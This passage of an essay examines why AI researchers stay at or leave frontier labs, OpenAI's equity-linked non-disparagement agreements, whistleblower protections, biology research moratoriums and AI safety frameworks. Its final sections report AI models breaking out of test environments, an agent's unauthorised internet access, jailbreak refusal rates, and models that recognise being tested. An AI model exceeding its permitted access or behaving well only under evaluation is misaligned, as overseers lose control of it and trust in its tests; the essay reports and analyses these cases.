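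Anthropic's leaders also seem to worry about the effect of money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, and that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer staff are joining for the right reasons. The company cannot learn much from the question, since any candidate can guess the right answer. One anonymous applicant nevertheless claimed to have told the interviewer they would not be happy.

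### Status, friends and divided work

Jacob Coxon said in an interview that his colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", when Anthropic and its competitors would decide everyone's fate (IBTimes Australia, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*). People who believe this see their job as one of the most important in history, and if they resign they can only watch. Someone who resigns publicly over safety also implies that friends who stay are doing something wrong. Nobody has measured how much these considerations influence decisions to stay, and few people would give them as a reason.

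The way companies divide the work makes it easier to stay. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Other teams then train the model to carry out tasks, different teams test it for dangerous abilities, and executives decide whether to release it. Each person can truthfully say that their part did not decide the outcome, and even the executives can point to their competitors.

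The psychologist Stanley Milgram tested the effect of divided work in his obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but most participants seem to have believed they were real. In one standard version, 26 of 40 people continued to the highest voltage. When participants had only a supporting task and somebody else, secretly Milgram's accomplice, worked the switch, 37 of 40 stayed to the end.

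Milgram's experiments are more relevant to developers who endanger strangers than the experiments on curiosity are, because the apparent harm fell on another person. But his participants had only an hour, faced a stern man in a lab coat and could not consult anybody, whereas many AI researchers argue about the danger openly.

### How OpenAI tied shares to silence

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned, if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that this promise existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper described it in Vox on 17 May.

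A second article by Piper, on 22 May, used company documents to show that OpenAI had given at least some departing employees only seven days to sign. The documents also allowed OpenAI to exclude former staff from the sales at which they could exchange their equity for cash. Because OpenAI was private, equity they could not sell at these sales was worth little in practice, so the company could punish a critic without confiscating anything.

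Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that its leaders would behave responsibly. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* recounts that he refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company. The New York Times put the equity he was risking at about $1.7 million, which he said was around 85% of his family's wealth.

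Sam Altman responded the day after the first article. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about it. Piper's second article made it harder to accept that he had not known, because it reported that in April 2023 he had signed the incorporation papers that gave the company these powers. He could have signed them without reading them closely. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, unless that promise had been mutual.

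OpenAI's arrangement had lasted for years, but the company gave way within a week of the first report. The arrangement depended on secrecy, which the agreement itself imposed, so one person willing to lose the money and one reporter were enough to end it. Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. In July 2024 one of its founders acknowledged that some of its past exit agreements had contained promises not to criticise the company, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

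### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after about four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that his first shares would have vested after six months, so he left with none. That would have been at about the time of the company's listing.

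He had therefore given up all his Anthropic equity, but he still owned equity in OpenAI, a competitor he had criticised at least as sharply. He also had less to lose by leaving than a colleague with four years of friendships and a half-vested grant, though others who resigned over safety had mostly waited until their shares had presumably vested.

In his seven posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence. He called entering this race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", as quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. He wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also asked researchers still at the companies whether they should keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or demand different conditions.

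In interviews he was milder about Anthropic than the posts suggested. According to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), he called it "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and said it was not currently cutting corners. He said current models posed no risk of extinction, but he feared later pressure. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills, adding that the company sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China. He had at first planned to leave without a public warning. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was quitting the industry altogether.

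Coxon's colleagues, including Evan Hubinger, mostly agreed with him. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Joe Benton calling his account "broadly accurate". Marks called the posts "very worth reading" and wrote that he had signed the employees' letter of July 2026 because many staff "desperately want to slow down". Amodei reportedly told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), objects that Amodei agreed only with the diagnosis, because he proposed slowing development down, while Coxon had suggested a ban.

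Several people who shared most of Coxon's beliefs drew the opposite conclusion about their own jobs. Marks says he stays because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely. A pretraining researcher could hardly give that reason, since the job is to make models more capable.

### What departures do to those who remain

When worried people leave, a company can become less worried although nobody there has changed their mind. Suppose 80 staff put the danger at 5% and 20 put it at 30%. The average is:

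(80 × 5% + 20 × 30%) / 100 = 10%

If the 20 leave, the mean falls to 5%. The median is 5% both before and after they leave, so a survey that reported only the median would not show the change.

The company also loses people who would object. If managers pick five of the original 100 staff at random to review a training run, there is a 68% chance that at least one of them is among the worried 20. Once those 20 have left, the chance is zero. The remaining staff could mistake their agreement with each other for evidence that the danger was never serious, and new recruits would not know that anyone had thought otherwise.

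The effect on the industry depends on where worried staff go. If they join a competitor, the average level of worry rises there and falls at the company they left. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and others have followed them. Such moves could help explain why Coxon found people at Anthropic more aware of the danger. If worried staff leave the industry, as he did, the average can fall at both companies.

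El Observador counts twelve public departures from OpenAI and Anthropic over safety or related concerns, starting with Anthropic's founders. Eight were from OpenAI in 2024, and only two were from Anthropic. This fits the idea that OpenAI lost many of its worried staff, but twelve people are a tiny share of the workforce, and the list leaves out anyone who left quietly. Marks's impression that senior staff are the most concerned also suggests that worried people have stayed at Anthropic.

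Departures can also embolden the people who stay. In another of Milgram's variations, two apparent fellow participants, both actors, refused to continue. Only 4 of the 40 real participants continued to the end, compared with 26 in the standard version. Seeing others refuse seems to have shown them that refusing was possible.

Something similar may have happened after Coxon's posts, when employees with a lot to lose publicly confirmed that they feared extinction. None of those quoted here left as he did, so his example seems to have made it easier to speak but not to leave. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, since people may find an opinion more plausible simply from hearing it repeated. Lichtenberg points out that this effect can amplify true warnings as well as false ones.

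### Staying to object

When worried employees leave, fewer people remain to raise concerns, which is also an argument for staying. A worried employee who stays can refuse a particular task, ask for another test, or speak up in a meeting where everyone else is content. The argument holds only if such objections sometimes change what the company does.

In 2018, Google staff learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, in a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The resignations may have made the letter more credible, so it is hard to say how much the staff who stayed achieved on their own.

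The success was also limited. Other companies took over the work on Maven, which is consistent with the replaceability argument, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons. Staff had permanently ended Google's work on one contract, but they had no way to make the company keep its pledge.

Jan Leike had less success at OpenAI. He jointly led a team working on how to control superintelligence, to which the company had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then broke up the team. Leike was senior, respected and in charge of the problem he was worried about, so a junior researcher would need a reason to expect to do better.

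Employees have the most power when they threaten to leave together. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 staff signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, and he returned within days. But they were defending their chief executive against the board that was supposed to restrain him. A planned share sale that would have made many of them rich was also at risk. Staff could use the same threat to stop a dangerous project, if enough of them cared more about stopping it than about their shares.

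Anthropic gives its staff a vote on some special matters through shares that have no financial value. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more influence to people who plan to give their money away, but also to those who joined early and have the most to pledge. Together, the founders and employees can overrule the trust that appoints most of the board.

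### Protection for people who speak up

Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former employees from their promises. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to do four things:

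- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- let current and former staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism
- not punish anyone who goes public after other channels have failed

The letter itself protected nobody, because companies were free to ignore it. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. That October, Anthropic adopted part of the first request when it promised in its safety framework that no agreement would stop staff from raising safety concerns. Coxon's case is at least consistent with that promise, as he criticised the company at length within hours of resigning.

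In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American investment markets, that the company's agreements illegally discouraged people from contacting regulators. Existing securities law forbids companies from discouraging such contact, whatever the complaint is about. But the law protects reports about breaches of securities rules, and a company can do work that endangers the world without breaching those rules.

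California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model in a way that injures or kills someone. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

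No employee seems to have used SB 53 publicly yet. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information about reports every year, and this should show whether anyone has used the law privately.

Coxon's posts would probably have fallen outside it. He worked on pretraining, not safety incidents, and he addressed the public rather than an official. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, and he thought its current models could not cause extinction, so he would have struggled to point to a specific danger or a broken rule. He objected to a lawful strategy that the company describes openly.

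Later laws do not fill this gap. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no equivalent section, so staff there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go public, but again they must be reporting a breach. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers across the United States, including contractors, whether they report dangers or violations. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

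Staff can also complain inside the company. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to provide an anonymous channel for employees covered by the law, to give the person who complained monthly updates, and to inform directors every quarter. OpenAI has a hotline, and Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety framework anonymously. These channels suit someone who has noticed a skipped test that the directors don't know about, but they offer little to someone who objects to the directors' own plan. The companies do not seem to publish how often staff use them.

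All these rules protect people from punishment, but Coxon was not punished. He resigned, so he would have lost his unvested shares under any of them. Companies could reduce that loss by letting shares vest sooner. OpenAI made a small change of this kind in December 2025, when, according to The Wall Street Journal, it stopped making new staff wait six months for their first shares. It did this to reassure recruits who feared being dismissed before any of their shares vested.

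## When biologists stopped or slowed their own research

An employee who resigns stops only their own work, but biologists have sometimes left a whole line of research alone, although many of them wanted to pursue it. They did so with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, bird flu in 2012, and mirror life since 2024. These halts held, which suggests that curiosity and competition don't always win.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

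Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and give people cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

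The technique soon became much easier, and other scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. Berg gathered a small committee in April 1974. That July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into them. The halt was to last until people had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique, so they were asking for limits on their own work as well as their rivals'.

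Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* describes an earlier attempt at restraint that failed. In 1939 a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the effort collapsed that spring.

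In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed on graded containment, in which the more dangerous an experiment seemed, the stricter the precautions had to be. These precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and restricted rooms, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They thought that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous experiments.

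Most of the work could therefore restart after about seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology research, turned the principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

The scientists who agreed to this cared about the research they were postponing. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) said that the technique "promises to revolutionize the practice of molecular biology". But they gave up little, because the halt was short, few laboratories had mastered the technique, and they could still do plenty of other interesting experiments.

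The first well-known breach of the NIH guidelines came in 1977. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the material once it realised the mistake. Nobody was hurt, and NIH certified the carrier soon afterwards. But the rule had slowed the team down in a race that could make its members famous.

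### Whether Asilomar protected the public or the scientists

Critics say Asilomar mainly protected scientists from outside regulation. Nearly everyone with a say was a scientist, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. That left laboratory safety, on which biologists could claim to be the experts. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* notes that the meeting's broader meaning is still disputed.

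Some of what happened at the meeting supports the critics. Lawyers warned the participants that they could be sued if someone got sick, and observers thought this made many of them more willing to accept rules. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the purpose of the guidelines as letting the science "proceed without undue risk", which is a different aim from asking whether it should proceed.

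In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT for several months, until a panel of ordinary residents recommended allowing it under stricter conditions. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, but none passed. Many biologists lobbied against the bills and could argue that the NIH guidelines made them unnecessary.

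Still, a group that mainly wanted to avoid regulation would have done better to keep quiet in 1974, because the letter first drew politicians' attention to the research. It seems more likely that Berg and his colleagues were sincerely worried about safety and also wanted to keep control of the solution. These motives did not conflict much, because the technique turned out to be far safer than they had feared. We cannot tell from Asilomar what the same scientists would have done if the evidence had got worse.

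### Bird flu and the pauses of 2012 and 2014

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research. Biologists call this kind of work, which gives an organism new abilities, gain-of-function research.

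After a public outcry, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 on work to make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments consider what rules it needed. The pause lasted a year. In January 2013 the group declared it over wherever governments had settled the conditions for the work. Researchers in the United States or with American funding still had to wait for new rules.

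No signatory seems to have broken the pause, but both laboratories had already found out what they most wanted to know when it began, and journals published both studies in full before it ended. The researchers gave up a year of follow-up work. The sequence resembles J. Robert Oppenheimer's description of scientists who succeed first and argue afterwards.

Supporters of such experiments say that knowing how a virus could become more dangerous helps health officials recognise a threatening strain in nature and prepare vaccines for it. Opponents reply that an accident could start the pandemic the research is meant to prevent, and that safer methods can answer many of the same questions.

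The two sides also disagreed widely about the size of the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby used past laboratory infections to estimate a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory worked on such a virus, or one pandemic in every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. Fouchier used figures for his own laboratory's precautions and calculated that an infection there would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe. The estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Fouchier knew his laboratory better than his critics did, but he also wanted to continue, and it is hard to believe that anyone can be so sure of having thought of everything that could go wrong.

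In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. NIH's director later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when NIH added an extra stage of review for grants that proposed making viruses more dangerous, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). The following year the government approved work by both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories under the new system, but the public did not learn of the approvals until a journalist reported them in February 2019.

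### From a pause to a ban

The Covid pandemic made gain-of-function research a political issue, because many people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. Nobody has proved this or ruled it out. The Biden administration wrote a stricter policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump set it aside, signing an order to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

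NIH carried out the order in June. In a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH said it would end its support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign groups in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend all other support for such research until the new policy was in place. Scientists had 13 days to report any of their projects that met the definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

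The replacement came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one. These outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. The ban applies only if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences". If a project could *potentially* lead to one of the outcomes, the government may still fund it after a review.

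Whether research is banned depends on the line between a "substantial risk" and a potential outcome. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the wording is too vague. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. The government answers that the policy allows for essential medical products, and that the possible benefits of some experiments can never justify the danger.

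In mid-November 2026, potentially dangerous projects that NIH had already identified were still paused while the agency worked on its own instructions, according to Harvard Medical School. The suspension had by then lasted about 17 months, longer than the researchers' own pause of 2012, and researchers had no say in when it would end. The policy does not ban privately funded research, and the government says a ban would require a new law. Universities that receive federal money must report such work each year, but companies that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures.

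### Giving up mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Life uses only one form of each, with right-handed DNA and left-handed building blocks for proteins. No mirror bacterium exists, but one would be built from the opposite forms. The immune system recognises invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so it might fail to detect it. Natural predators and many antibiotics might also fail to kill it.

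In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. Common Dreams quotes them as writing that mirror organisms "should not be created" unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders not to pay for attempts. Some of the 38 had worked on creating mirror life themselves, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, but unlike the flu researchers, they decided to stop before they had the result.

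The danger was public knowledge long before anyone acted on it. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop at the US National Academies, Smith (2025) quoted a 1992 letter in *Science* warning that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life. Yet in 2019 the National Science Foundation gave nearly $4 million to two projects that aimed "to design, construct, and safely deploy" mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Nobody had by then examined the danger in as much detail as the 2024 report later did, and people excited about a project can easily set aside a sentence in an old letter.

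Funders have responded more firmly than the participants at expert meetings. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation refuses to fund work to create mirror organisms, and several other American funders have taken similar positions. The federal policy of July 2026 lists creating mirror organisms as a form of dangerous gain-of-function research, although only in a footnote. More than 150 experts discussed the risks in Paris in June 2025, and others met in Manchester that September. The National Academies also held a workshop that September, but workshops of this kind never produce recommendations.

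Scientists still disagree about how much to forbid. Kate Adamala, who helped give the warning, would like a treaty against mirror cells but thinks one is unlikely, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of 'Mirror Life'* (2025). Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China calls for more dialogue. He is trying to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could help produce drugs that last longer in the body, but it might also bring a mirror cell closer. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* points out that no established way exists to decide which of this research to restrict.

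Some critics think the scientists have given up very little. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering, quotes a physician who called the warning "virtue signalling", and another critic who said that by renouncing something decades away, scientists could avoid the harder question of gain-of-function research. BBC Science Focus reports that mirror organisms are probably 10 to 30 years off and that no group is known to be building one. So nobody has had a real chance to break the agreement. But having little to give up is also a good reason to stop now. In twenty years, companies may have invested money and researchers may be a few months from success, which would make stopping much harder.

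### How review boards and biosafety committees work

A moratorium asks scientists to restrain themselves, whereas institutional review gives somebody else the power to restrain them.

In the United States, researchers who want to run a federally funded study on people normally have to submit the plan to an institutional review board, often at their own university. They explain what will happen to the participants, what could go wrong and how they will ask for consent. The board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. It can approve the study, demand changes or refuse, and the university's officials cannot overrule a refusal. However, under federal rules, the boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, so their review does not cover harm that the findings might cause to people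 outside the study.

Biosafety committees, which grew out of Asilomar, come closer to considering risk to others. A researcher tells the committee which genes, organisms and containment they plan to use. The committee can require stricter containment or withhold approval. At least two of its members must come from outside the institution to represent the local community. For a few kinds of experiment, the researcher also needs permission from NIH.

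The U.S. government's 2026 policy adds two bodies to the review of research on dangerous organisms. Scientists declare in writing whether a project might fall under the rules. If it might, a panel at their institution helps assess the risks and benefits, and a single national board then makes a recommendation to the funding agency. Members of the panel and the board must have no conflicts of interest. Penalties for a false declaration include losing federal funding for up to five years. The national board may check a random sample of up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless, although the funding agencies are supposed to look at all of them.

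In the magic-trick experiments, curious people accepted more risk without misjudging it. So a reviewer who doesn't much care about the answer could agree with the applicant about the danger and still sensibly reject the project.

This advantage shrinks when reviewers come from the same field, because they may find the question equally fascinating and may want lenient treatment for their own projects. The new policy requires institutional panels to have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, but only encourages them to include outsiders from the community. The national board is broader and includes experts in ethics, law enforcement and public health. Reviewers can also be too cautious, since people will blame them for an accident but rarely for preventing a discovery.

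A large survey of American review boards by Bradford Gray and colleagues, published in 1978, found that the boards asked for changes or more information in around half of all proposals and rejected very few. This might mean that the boards were timid, or that researchers rarely submitted plans they expected the boards to reject. The refusal rate doesn't measure how many dangerous ideas researchers dropped before applying.

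The decisions may also depend heavily on who is reviewing. In 2001 the psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog reported an experiment in which pairs of committees judged the same 150 proposals for research on animals. The committees in each pair agreed no more often than chance would predict.

For the most dangerous viruses, the larger problem may be that few projects reach a reviewer. By early 2023, the federal panel set up in 2017 had examined only three. When researchers at Boston University made a hybrid coronavirus in 2022, NIH asked why they had not consulted it first. The university replied that its own biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work, and that NIH had not paid for it. Since June 2025, NIH has expected institutions to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees' meetings, which should provide better evidence of how often these committees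 reject projects.

### What made restraint possible

The biologists' halts held partly because few people could break them. In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and in 2012 most of the leading flu groups could sign one letter. The unilateralist's curse is much weaker with so few actors. The signatories also stopped together, so nobody fell behind a rival by being careful.

Most of these laboratories also depended on the same few funders, above all NIH. Unlike a letter, a funder can stop a scientist who disagrees with the halt, but only if it funds that scientist's work.

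The research was also hard to hide from colleagues. A biologist who secretly broke the moratorium could have satisfied their curiosity, but publishing the result would have exposed the breach, so ambition, which usually makes scientists hurry, gave them a reason to wait. The need to publish restrains a company less, because it can profit from a result it never publishes. Frontier AI companies are few, like the laboratories of 1974, but they have no common funder and can keep much of their research secret.

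Finally, the scientists who stopped could expect to start again. The 1974 letter promised a conference and the flu researchers promised to pause for 60 days, so signing only meant waiting longer for an answer. Opponents of mirror life offer no date for resuming, but they leave biologists free to study individual mirror molecules and build ordinary synthetic cells, which lets them pursue most of the interesting questions.

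A halt is easier to accept when researchers are promised that they can resume the work, but that promise also limits what the halt can achieve. The recombinant DNA and bird flu experiments both resumed under stricter rules. Only the mirror-life scientists have tried to permanently give up a goal, and they did so while it was still decades away.

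## What AI companies do to restrain themselves

Frontier AI companies wrote most of the restraints on their work themselves, because they have no equivalent of the funders who support moratoriums in biology, whose money even biologists who dislike a moratorium usually need. The most developed restraint is the safety framework, in which a company publishes the safeguards that each dangerous capability requires before work continues. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also halted some of their own work, and people at both companies asked for measures that would slow everyone down together.

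### How a safety framework works

A company with a finished model and a rival close behind has a strong incentive to decide that the model is safe enough. A safety framework is meant to settle the question earlier. Before any of its models can do something very dangerous, the company sets a threshold for that ability and lists the safeguards it would need if a model reached it. It tests each new model, and if one reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company has to hold it back. NASA's engineers got used to damaged seals by comparing each flight with the last. With a fixed threshold, AI developers can compare each model with a standard set in advance, rather than only with the previous model.

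GPT-6 Astra went through the whole sequence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a Critical threshold for cybersecurity that a model can reach in two ways. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework requires. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House.

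OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into attacks. But those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In further tests led by human experts, it worked out how to take control of a computer when the user's browser opened a file. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model.

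The framework then required safeguards against two dangers. Criminals might use Astra for hacking, so OpenAI trained it to refuse. Astra turned down 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol. The model might also attack something without being asked. To test this, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Only a small group of testers got access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

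The threshold led to tests, a delay and better safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged whether the safeguards were good enough. About one trick request in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals. Other filters may catch many of those, but whether the remainder is small enough is a matter of judgement, and a company that wants to release a model may be lenient.

A framework also works only if the tests detect the danger. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Testing may get harder because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only for that reason could pass without being safe.

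### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy defined levels of capability, matched each with the safeguards needed to keep the risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause development if it could not provide those safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which stated that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outpaced the company's safety procedures.

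Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy drops the pledge and relies on published risk reports and safety plans. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's main reason, according to PC Gamer, was that stopping alone achieves little while everyone else carries on. The company also reviewed the policy's effects so far, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarises as mixed. The policy had produced somewhat stronger safeguards and prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and California and New York then put the idea into law. But it had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and governments had done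 little. Pausing alone makes most sense if it might persuade rivals or governments to act, and Anthropic had seen few signs that it would.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this reasoning, since a cautious team that falls behind leaves the result to the others. But it also suggests that the new rule is weak. In the model, a leading team that knows its rivals' capabilities is careful when it is far ahead and reckless when the race is close. A policy of pausing only with a significant lead is therefore nearly what that team would do without a policy, and it does not require a pause in close races, which are the most dangerous in the model.

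Critics were angrier about the broken promise. An Anthropic insider, giving personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The insider concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalls asking Anthropic employees about this more than a dozen times. He says they almost always told him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

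This is one person's memory, but it fits the insider's admission. Perhaps the employees believed what they said and had not read the warning closely. Either way, some people probably judged Anthropic more kindly because of a pledge that did not bind it. The company deserves some credit for openly dropping a promise it no longer meant to keep, but doing so also gives people less reason to rely on similar promises, such as Dario Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

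### The halts of 2026

Despite this, both companies stopped some of their work within months. Most of what they stopped was reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face and signs that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
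| OpenAI, September | An agent's unauthorised internet access on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | The release of one model | Permanent, but a successor came out seven weeks later |
| Anthropic, after July | Break-ins during cybersecurity tests | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and riskier training tasks | Several weeks, longer for some tasks |

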